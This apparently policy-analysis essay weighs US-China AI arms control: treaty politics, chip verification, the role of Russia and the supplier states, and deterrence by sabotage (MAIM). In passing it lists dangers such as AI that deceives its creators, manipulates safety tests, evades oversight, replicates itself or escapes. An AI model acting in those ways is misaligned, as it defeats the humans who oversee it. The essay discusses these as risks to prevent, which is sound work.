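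Washington could test these claims by proposing specific terms. If China rejected even a ceiling that let it catch up, Dodge and Hochberg would be wrong about its interest in arms control. If China accepted a ceiling but rejected a freeze, Salib's account would look more plausible.

### Dangers that both countries share

The case for a deal rests on dangers that neither government can remove alone. Chinese law can stop a Chinese company from releasing an unsafe agent, but it cannot stop an American company's agents from breaking into Chinese networks. If any company lost control of a much more capable system, both countries could suffer. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, points out that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before.

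Both countries also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists who use AI. Semafor reports that Bessent wanted the talks to cover ways of keeping powerful models away from such groups. Rules in several places already overlap on this. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds a shared instinct to test models for a few grave dangers before release, and notes that China, California and New York all have rules on reporting serious incidents. But governments can write such rules separately, so misuse by third parties is a better argument for cooperation than for inspectors.

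China's leaders have another reason to want control, since their early AI rules centered on political censorship. With the arrival of AI agents, official concern has moved from what AI systems output to what actions they take, according to the research group Concordia AI. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety evaluation results alongside a release in the past year.

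Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Center remembers courteous officials who sought geopolitical advantage.

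Center thinks some of this has changed, with more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously, the leadership speaking about them a little more openly, and China more confident now that it has several capable models. The writer Sebastian Mallaby came away with a similar impression after eight days visiting Chinese AI institutes and companies, including Huawei. He told The Wire China that people raised AI safety without being asked, which surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. But people who agree to meet a visiting author are not a representative sample, and they do not decide China's arms control policy.

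Chinese scholars are cautious too. Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, said he was "not that optimistic" about getting beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two governments might take separate steps on safety and share more information. Others in China support talks about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but do not want security used as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

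Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, endorsed a set of red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these as a ban on developing AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. The article also sets out a plan for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross these lines.

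The red lines show that Americans are not alone in worrying about these dangers. But the scientists cannot commit their governments, and a developer can report to its own government without admitting foreign inspectors. Decisions that require a government to give something up would be better evidence. In mid-2026 the Trump administration kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. If Beijing held back a leading Chinese model for the same reason, its calls for human control would be more credible.

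### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman bases her proposal on these shared dangers. She doubts that the two governments will soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, so she wants them to agree only on what counts as a catastrophe. Her list resembles the scientists' red lines. It includes AI that replicates on its own, speeds up the development of its successors, evades oversight or enables great biological or cyber harm.

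The two governments would then choose early warning signs and agree in advance how to respond to them. Wagman suggests watching for rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, for more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and for sudden jumps in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. She considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit, because neither side would have to give anything up until the signs appeared.

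That makes the pact easier to sign but harder to apply. The leading country will probably see the warning signs first, in its own laboratories. If only the country that sees them has to slow down, the pact penalises the leader. If both must slow down, the leader could report the signs just as its rival was catching up. The signs are also harder to check than the number of chips, because a company can choose among several ways to measure AI's share of its research and may pick the one that keeps it below the threshold.

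Wagman's pact also depends on cheaters facing serious consequences. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. Its members review one another's controls, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks are more cautious about dealing with the listed countries, which puts pressure on small economies. Listing would be harder to use against the United States or China, and the task force has never listed either.

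Before anyone signed a pact, evaluators in both countries could test the warning signs on existing models and compare the dates on which each sign would have appeared. If the two teams disagreed about past models, their governments would probably disagree more about a new one.

The Korea Times column makes a more modest proposal. It opposes any package deal and argues that each government should see enough of what the other fears, and how the other is responding, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. It also calls for keeping the talks separate from the trade dispute so that neither side uses safety as a bargaining chip.

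### Washington's votes

The American president may be as hard to persuade as China's. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump replied that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI wins". In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, favours continuous talks but says they must avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics at all costs, for fear that the United States would restrain itself and its competitor would not. Semafor found that opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a channel but wanted to see the details.

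Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. They interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded in *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty* that no treaty is coming if things continue as they are. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the Senate's consent, and Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" for that reason on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira.

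He had sounded more open a few months earlier, in July 2026, when NonZero quoted him saying that a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". He reasoned that Washington could not delay dangerous American models for long if China went ahead with its own, so it would have to reach an enforceable agreement or disrupt China's AI industry by means short of war. The two positions are compatible, since a country can need a mutual limit and still be unable to pass a treaty.

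The Senate can approve a treaty only with the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. It approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with only 48 votes in favor. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need support from both.

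Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement. A 1961 law bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, but it is debatable whether AI training runs count as armaments. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for a five-year limit on American and Soviet missile launchers. The two-thirds rule therefore makes a treaty unlikely, but the United States could still accept a binding limit.

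An agreement that rests only on a president's signature is less durable than one the Senate has approved. President Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Trump left it three years later. Beijing would remember that, and it might also remember that Trump left the INF Treaty, which had overwhelming Senate support.

An AI agreement with inspection rights would probably still need legislation from Congress, unless every company consented to inspection. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass a law on how inspectors could enter private plants, including how officials would get a warrant if the owner refused.

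Public opinion might make some of these votes easier. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. It would be more useful to know whether Americans would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres in return for access to Chinese ones.

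### Chinese inspectors in American companies

American companies would have particular reasons to object to Chinese inspectors. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency said that Chinese laboratories were taking data from their American rivals in an organised way, and that Beijing probably knew about it. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, was normal in the industry. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to its Claude model and kept the exchanges as training data.

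A company that believes this will not want a Chinese official near its training code. The Reagan administration had similar second thoughts about Soviet inspectors in 1987, but most of the sites it opened belonged to the military. Under an AI agreement, private firms would bear much of the risk, and they could lobby Congress against it. Managed access would help, especially if inspectors only had to count chips.

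Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Wagman thinks these evaluators could provide part of the technical basis for a pact, but notes that placing them in laboratories does not solve the problem between rival governments. A company might welcome an evaluator from a neutral institute but refuse one who reported to Beijing. The companies that call for international coordination could show how much inspection they would accept by inviting Chinese observers to a trial inspection at a site with nothing secret.

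### Whether a disaster would change minds

Several people on both sides of the argument expect governments to act only after a disaster. Jiang said concrete steps between the two countries "might also need some accident or crisis". The Harris brothers are preparing for an "AI Chernobyl". In their example, 93 million people lose electricity for a month and two million die, after which Trump meets Xi to negotiate a slowdown. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocks do more than years of debate to produce rules for new technology.

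The usual precedent for a crisis leading to arms control is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that earlier nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantive. Within about nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. China never went through a crisis like that, which the Council considers one source of Chinese scepticism about arms control.

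This account leaves out some of the preparation. Washington and Moscow had both signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions there and allowed inspections, and Western governments had already drafted the limited test ban. More importantly, neither 1963 agreement provided for inspectors.

The real Chernobyl had a similar effect. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The convention did not set limits on reactors or create new inspectors. The shocks of 2026 have also led only to light commitments so far. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks, and the two governments agreed to create an incident channel after the Hugging Face attack.

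A disaster can also drive governments apart. Covid-19 killed millions, and Washington and Beijing spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. An AI disaster would invite the same argument, especially if investigators could not tell whose system had caused it or whether someone had released it on purpose. The leaders in the Cuban missile crisis did not face that uncertainty, because both knew who had put the missiles there.

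A disaster would help a deal by raising both governments' estimate of d, the chance in the earlier calculation that the race ruins everyone. If it instead convinced each government that the other country was to blame, they might decide that winning mattered even more. Their reactions to smaller incidents offer some evidence of how they would respond. A government that shared its logs after the next agent escaped would be more likely to cooperate after a disaster than one that accused the other.

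Wagman (2026) rejects waiting, which she calls "surrender", because the first catastrophe may be too large to recover from. The Harris brothers do not want to wait passively either. They warn that after a disaster Washington would have to confirm that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to do so with confidence does not yet exist. Leaders who demanded a deal within weeks could use only the drafts and monitoring equipment already prepared.

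## Russia and the other powers a deal would need

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that build leading AI models, but not the factories that make their chips or every country where a company could put a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Which other states must join, and how soon, depends on what each could do outside the deal.

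| What a state could do outside a deal | Examples | What the deal would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Train advanced models | France, Britain, India, later Russia | The same training limit and a chip register |
| Supply chips or the means to make them | Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Production and sales records, monitors in factories |
| Host other countries' data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Access to sites that foreign companies use |
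| Sabotage equipment or steal models | Russia, Britain, France | A promise to leave monitoring equipment alone |

### What Russia has and what it wants

Russia publishes little about its AI computing capacity. One of its few large machines with public specifications is Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. At a realistic speed, the machine would take about 58 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Russia has probably acquired more chips since then, despite sanctions, and its military may have computers it does not disclose. But Russia is still far behind the leading American companies, which use tens of thousands of newer chips for a single model.

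President Vladimir Putin said in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, according to Prime (2026), a state-owned business news agency. A week later, at a conference in Russia, he acknowledged that some countries invest far more money but said Russian specialists could compete with theirs. He also named shortages of electricity and complex components as bottlenecks in the race, Vesti (2026) reported. His answer to the electricity shortage is to build data centres near existing power stations, especially nuclear ones.

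The conference speech is the clearest recent statement of Putin's views on AI limits. RIA Novosti Crimea (2026) quotes him as saying that blocking the technology is "simply impossible" and that Russia should avoid excessive bans. But he was also worried about security. He said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks, and he wanted rules on which steps an AI agent may not take without a human.

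That resembles what Xi and Trump have said about human control, so Russia could probably join a declared norm on the subject. It might object to some kinds of inspection, though. Putin said Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, because a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users. A foreign inspector who examined training data or approved training methods would interfere with that, but one who only counted chips would not.

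Russia has opposed international limits on military AI before. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 countries voted in favour. As early as 2017, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to the Russian news agency Regnum (2026).

### What the three leaders discussed in Shenzhen

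Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the South China Morning Post reported that they might agree on controlling the use of AI in nuclear command systems. One of its sources said Beijing had suggested discussing nuclear transparency instead of holding full negotiations on strategic stability. Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms control researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, doubted the report because China had shown no interest in nuclear transparency before. He told Lenta.ru (2026), a Russian news site, that "nobody is ready for serious transparency in this area" and that working-level talks at the UN were enough for now.

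The meeting lasted an hour and a half and produced no such agreement. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the subjects of the joint text as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war. AI also came up at the meeting. Prime reported that Putin said afterwards that everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI so that they did not threaten security, but he did not say which uses.

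Trump was just as vague about his separate talk with Xi. He said they both thought safeguards would be good, "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that officials from the three countries would stay in touch, which may give Washington and Beijing a channel for including Russia if they ever want one.

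### Why a state far behind might refuse inspectors

Russia would benefit if the United States and China limited their AI. It has little chance of winning the race itself, and a pause would give it time to catch up. But it would get most of that benefit without signing anything. Let G be what a lagging state gains if the two leaders keep to a limit, and π how much likelier the limit is to survive if that state joins. Let B be whatever the leaders offer it for joining, and x what it loses by admitting inspectors and accepting the limit itself. It joins if

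πG + B ≥ x.

While the state has few chips, π is small because the leaders can tolerate its absence. Suppose G = 10, π = 0.05 and x = 3. The state then gains only 0.5 from making the deal more durable, so the leaders would have to offer benefits worth at least 2.5. If its computing capacity grows until the leaders would abandon the deal without it, π might rise to 0.4. The state would then gain 4 and join without any offer. These numbers are invented, but a lagging state may become easier to recruit as leaving it out becomes more dangerous. It could also refuse to join until the leaders offered more.

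Russia probably has a lot to lose from inspections. Inspectors who counted its chips would learn how few it has, how it gets around sanctions and perhaps which military institutes use the chips. China resists nuclear limits partly because its arsenal is small, and Russia is in a similar position in AI. Russia did accept American inspectors at its nuclear bases, but its arsenal was roughly equal to the American one and it had equal rights to inspect American bases.

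The leaders could offer Russia chips for permitted uses, or relief from sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and imposing sanctions on states that refuse. More sanctions would add little pressure on Russia, which is already heavily sanctioned. China would have more influence, since it and Russia already plan to cooperate on AI under their joint declaration of May 2026 (Gulf Today, 2026).

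### The countries that make the chips

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do more than Russia to make a deal between Washington and Beijing verifiable, because their companies are central to making AI chips. Taiwan has TSMC, and the Netherlands has ASML, which ships only about 40 to 50 of its most advanced chipmaking machines a year. Japanese companies dominate the supply of the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking and of the equipment that applies them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

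Inspectors could compare these companies' records. Nvidia's B200 chip, for instance, uses eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers reported shipping 8.4 million stacks for B200s in a year, enough for 1.05 million chips, but the plants that assemble the chips reported only a million, inspectors would have to account for 400,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 chips. Some might be in storage or damaged, but the gap would be worth investigating because 50,000 chips could exceed the proposed training limit in about 14 hours, even if each were only as fast as an H100.

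A cheat could hide chips from such a comparison only if companies in several countries falsified their records consistently. Neither the United States nor China can run this check alone, because most of the records and factories are in other jurisdictions. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could require their companies to report, and Taiwan could do the same under an arrangement like the one that lets nuclear inspectors in.

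The method would miss chips made entirely in China, where manufacturers already use older machines, including ones bought from ASML, and are learning to make the memory too. Those factories would need their own monitors. Delay by governments worsens the problem because, as Scher and colleagues warn, it makes the supply chain's bottlenecks more likely to ease.

Beijing might also distrust the records, because the four suppliers are American allies or partners. Chinese officials could ask to place their own monitors in a South Korean memory plant. The companies would resist, because South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung employees of passing memory technology to a Chinese competitor. A neutral team that saw only shipping totals would expose less of the companies' technology.

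### Pressure on the suppliers

The supplier governments already face pressure from both powers. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. Nexperia does not make AI chips, but the dispute showed how quickly a supplier can suffer for acting against Beijing's wishes.

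China can also withhold materials. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use goods to military users in Japan. Its suspended ban on selling the chipmaking materials gallium and germanium to the United States was due to be in question again in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington has different leverage, since American troops help protect Japan and South Korea, Taiwan relies on American weapons, and American export rules can stop South Korean companies from equipping their own factories in China.

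If Washington and Beijing both supported an agreement, the suppliers would not have to choose between them, but they would still lose money. A cap on chip production would hurt TSMC and SK Hynix more than almost any other company, and their governments would have no say in the two-member Executive Council. Scher and colleagues would let the Council add states with particular leverage over AI, but note that fewer members make an agreement easier to adjust.

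The worry arises because unanimous approval becomes less likely as members are added. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a proposal, two members would pass it 81 percent of the time and six only 53 percent. The suppliers could instead sign side agreements with the inspectorate to cover compensation and protect trade secrets, without getting a vote on every inspection or change to the limits.

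### Europe, India and the Gulf

The European Union already has legal powers close to inspection rights, but only over companies that offer their models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. If the information the developer provides is not enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

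But the EU does not cap training, and the AI Act excludes military and national security uses. A company could also keep a dangerous model inside its laboratory and never offer it to Europeans. European evaluators could still help a treaty, since they will have examined powerful models from both countries.

Britain and France each have the expertise to help with verification, but they disagreed over the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the summit France hosted in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed it, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Those objections support a more specific agreement, though Britain did not ask for a cap. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI,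 which suggests that it would be reluctant to accept a low cap.

India is more likely to object on principle to a deal between the United States and China. It never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because five countries may keep their weapons. An AI agreement that let the United States and China keep the best models would invite the same complaint. India's official AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint", and the government has arranged shared access to about 38,000 AI chips. These chips are of several types and belong to different providers, but the same number of H100s in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours.

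In the Gulf, the main issue is which country is responsible for a data centre. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough to power about 3.5 million H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. If a treaty made each country register only the chips on its own soil, an American company could train models in Abu Dhabi on chips that the American register didn't cover. To prevent this, the treaty would need either the Emirates' signature or a rule that companies remain bound wherever they operate.

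Many of these governments want access to AI at least as much as they want limits on it. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi and other Asian leaders at the Shenzhen summit called for AI to be fairly shared and regulated. A year earlier he had promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Washington rejects regulation through such bodies. A guaranteed supply of permitted computing might persuade more of these states to admit inspectors than a warning about superintelligence would.

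### Starting without the two leaders

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that a group of middle powers begin an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. Members would restrict dangerous AI research at home, monitor one another and put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. The pressure would grow as more states joined, until even the United States and China had reason to take part.

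The group's strength would depend on its members. A coalition of countries that buy AI could threaten to close their markets. One that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could slow the supply of new chips to both leaders. It could also test inspections on its own data centres, so that a working inspectorate would exist before the great powers needed one.

The main objection to a supply cutoff is that the two leading countries could ignore it. They already have enormous stocks of chips, which would keep working if deliveries stopped. They could also retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in San Diego, so an American ban on exporting it could stop Dutch production. Taiwan and South Korea also seem very unlikely to cut off the United States, because they rely on it for defence.

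Earlier campaigns by smaller powers had mixed results. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia never did. Ireland had more success when it began proposing measures against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. Ten years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The idea suited both superpowers because it restricted other countries and left their own arsenals alone. It is harder to persuade leading countries to accept an agreement that restricts them.

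### How long two signatures would be enough

A falling cost of training will bring more countries within reach of today's best models. If a leading model takes r times as much computation as an outsider can manage, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the outsider can match that model after

t = ln r / ln g years.

| Shortfall in computation | Need falls by two-thirds a year (g = 3) | By half (g = 2) | By a quarter (g = 1.33) |
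|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 4 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 10 years | 24 years |

Running for six months, Yandex's Chervonenkis could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or about 160 times as much. If the historical trend (g = 3) continues, Yandex could match Grok 4 with its 2021 machine after about four and a half years.

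Russia could shorten that time by buying more chips, or by starting from an open-weight model, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, and training it further. Money would not be much of an obstacle, since DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million. But developers elsewhere learn many of their methods from American and Chinese research, so their progress would probably slow if the two leaders also restricted that research. Matching a 2025 model would also still leave Russia short of superintelligence.

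An agreement between the United States and China alone therefore looks sufficient for about two years, provided that the supplier states cooperate from the beginning. American or Chinese companies might be able to move their training to the Gulf states within months of the announcement, so those states would have to join before then. France, Britain and India could join later, while their largest projects were still well behind. Russia could join last, but only as long as satellites could find any large data centre it built and it remained short of chips. If training methods kept improving at their historical rate, there would be perhaps four or five years to find terms Russia would accept.

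## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that cannot get a treaty, or doubts that inspectors would find anything, could still stop a rival's AI project by sabotaging it. The threat of such sabotage is the basis of MAIM, the standoff that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect among the great powers in a paper they wrote together. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it.

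The name MAIM, for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoes the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). The paper proposing MAIM appeared in March 2025, and critics soon attacked both the comparison and the strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

### Why a state would attack an AI project

The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from the claim that a country with sole access to AI scientists far better than human ones could develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this speed would matter more than any single weapon and might let the leader defeat a rival's nuclear forces. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, which would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system.

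A government in Russia's position therefore expects a disaster whether the rival project goes well or badly, and it may be too late to respond once the system works. Sabotage before then looks feasible. The most advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor defences against foreign spies, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. A government that understands this has little reason to start a project that its rivals will sabotage.

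All of this assumes that the leader would gain a very large advantage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, think it could probably steal an American model, and expect nuclear forces to survive an attack by a more advanced AI power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow quickly through "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. If such research ran ten times as fast as today's, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present rate. Nobody knows whether it would run that fast, because AI systems would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

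### From spying to strikes

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from mild to severe: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay by David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, says that climbing gradually makes some sense, because a mild attack gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it needs to do anything worse.

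Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder more predictable. Rivals would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as preparing a bid for dominance.

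Leaving a valuable industry exposed on purpose is a lot to ask, but the superpowers once did something similar. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to attack first and escape retaliation. Those defences might not have worked anyway, whereas good security at an AI laboratory does work against ordinary thieves. The strategy also requires companies to keep model weights away from terrorists, so they would need security that stopped a criminal gang but still let a foreign government in.

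### A description and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they recommend that governments preserve it and make it more orderly. The description and the recommendation need different evidence, because states might sabotage each other's projects even if doing so made everyone less safe.

In his December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for the descriptive claim. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down to avoid a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance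 that all three will happen. That chance would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

In its essay, MIRI asks why no threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress were already visible, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might leave no public trace, but a threat deters only if the other side hears it. In 2025, at least, the great powers had the means for MAIM but were not openly threatening to use them.

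The case for MAIM as a policy depends partly on values. Delaney points out that people disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, whether more time would make AI safe, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks only a long pause can prevent a catastrophe might accept some risk of strikes. Someone who wants the United States to win would want it to harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

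### Testing the threat

A short calculation shows when sabotage would make sense. Let s be the chance that it succeeds, q the chance that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, and L the loss if the rival does. Sabotage costs c, and it also has a chance e of starting a war that costs W. A state that weighs only these things acts if

s·q·L > c + e·W.

If s = 0.8, L = 100, c = 5, e = 0.1 and W = 200, the right-hand side is 25. When q is 0.4, the left-hand side is 32 and the state attacks. When q is 0.3, it is 24 and the state does not attack. These numbers are illustrative, but a small change in an estimate can reverse the decision. No intelligence service could reliably tell a 30 percent chance of dominance from a 40 percent one, since nothing like it has happened before. The rival would also have to guess which figure the other government believed.

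The other numbers matter too. The table shows how high q has to be before an attack is worthwhile.

| Assumptions | Attack only if q is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.31 |
| Sabotage succeeds half the time (s = 0.5) | 0.50 |
| War is twice as likely (e = 0.2) | 0.56 |
| War costs 1,000 instead of 200 | Never |
| Covert sabotage: rarely succeeds (s = 0.2), rarely starts a war (e = 0.01) | 0.35 |

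If a war would be ten times as bad as domination by the rival, a 10 percent risk of war is enough to rule out an attack. Covert sabotage is much safer, but in this example it succeeds so rarely that the state is hardly more willing to try it than a riskier attack.

Even a believable threat may not deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, its rival is 90 percent likely to attack, and an attack would work 80 percent of the time. The project then has a 28 percent chance of surviving, so continuing is worth 28. If an attack would also do other damage worth 10, whether or not it stopped the project, continuing is worth 19. A state that got nothing by stopping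 would still go ahead, but one that could keep ordinary AI services worth 20 would stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also don't expect any state to keep racing regardless of the consequences once it understands what its rivals would do. MIRI's essay says it is promising to combine the threats with an offer to share AI's benefits, which would make stopping more attractive.

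### Where to draw the line

AI research can become automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. MIRI's essay compares this gradual automation to "salami slicing", in which a state takes many small steps, none of which seems worth a fight. A model that writes better software for banks will probably also be better at AI research, so a government cannot identify dangerous projects by their stated purpose. Developers can also make a model more capable after training it, so tests during training may miss its later capabilities.

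Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems were designing their successors without human help. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft but is probably more cautious as a result.

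In both examples everyone would quickly know what had happened, because millions of people notice a blackout and radar can track an aircraft. But a laboratory that passes more of its research to AI each month looks much the same from outside, and its own managers may disagree about how much of the work the AI does. A vague line can deter an act that everyone can see, but it is much less useful when the two governments may not know whether the act has occurred.

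### False alarms

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways poor information could cause a disaster. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or American spies might watch the data centres closely and miss a new model design that needed far fewer of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and surprised many American officials and developers with how much it had achieved with limited resources. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the shock to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

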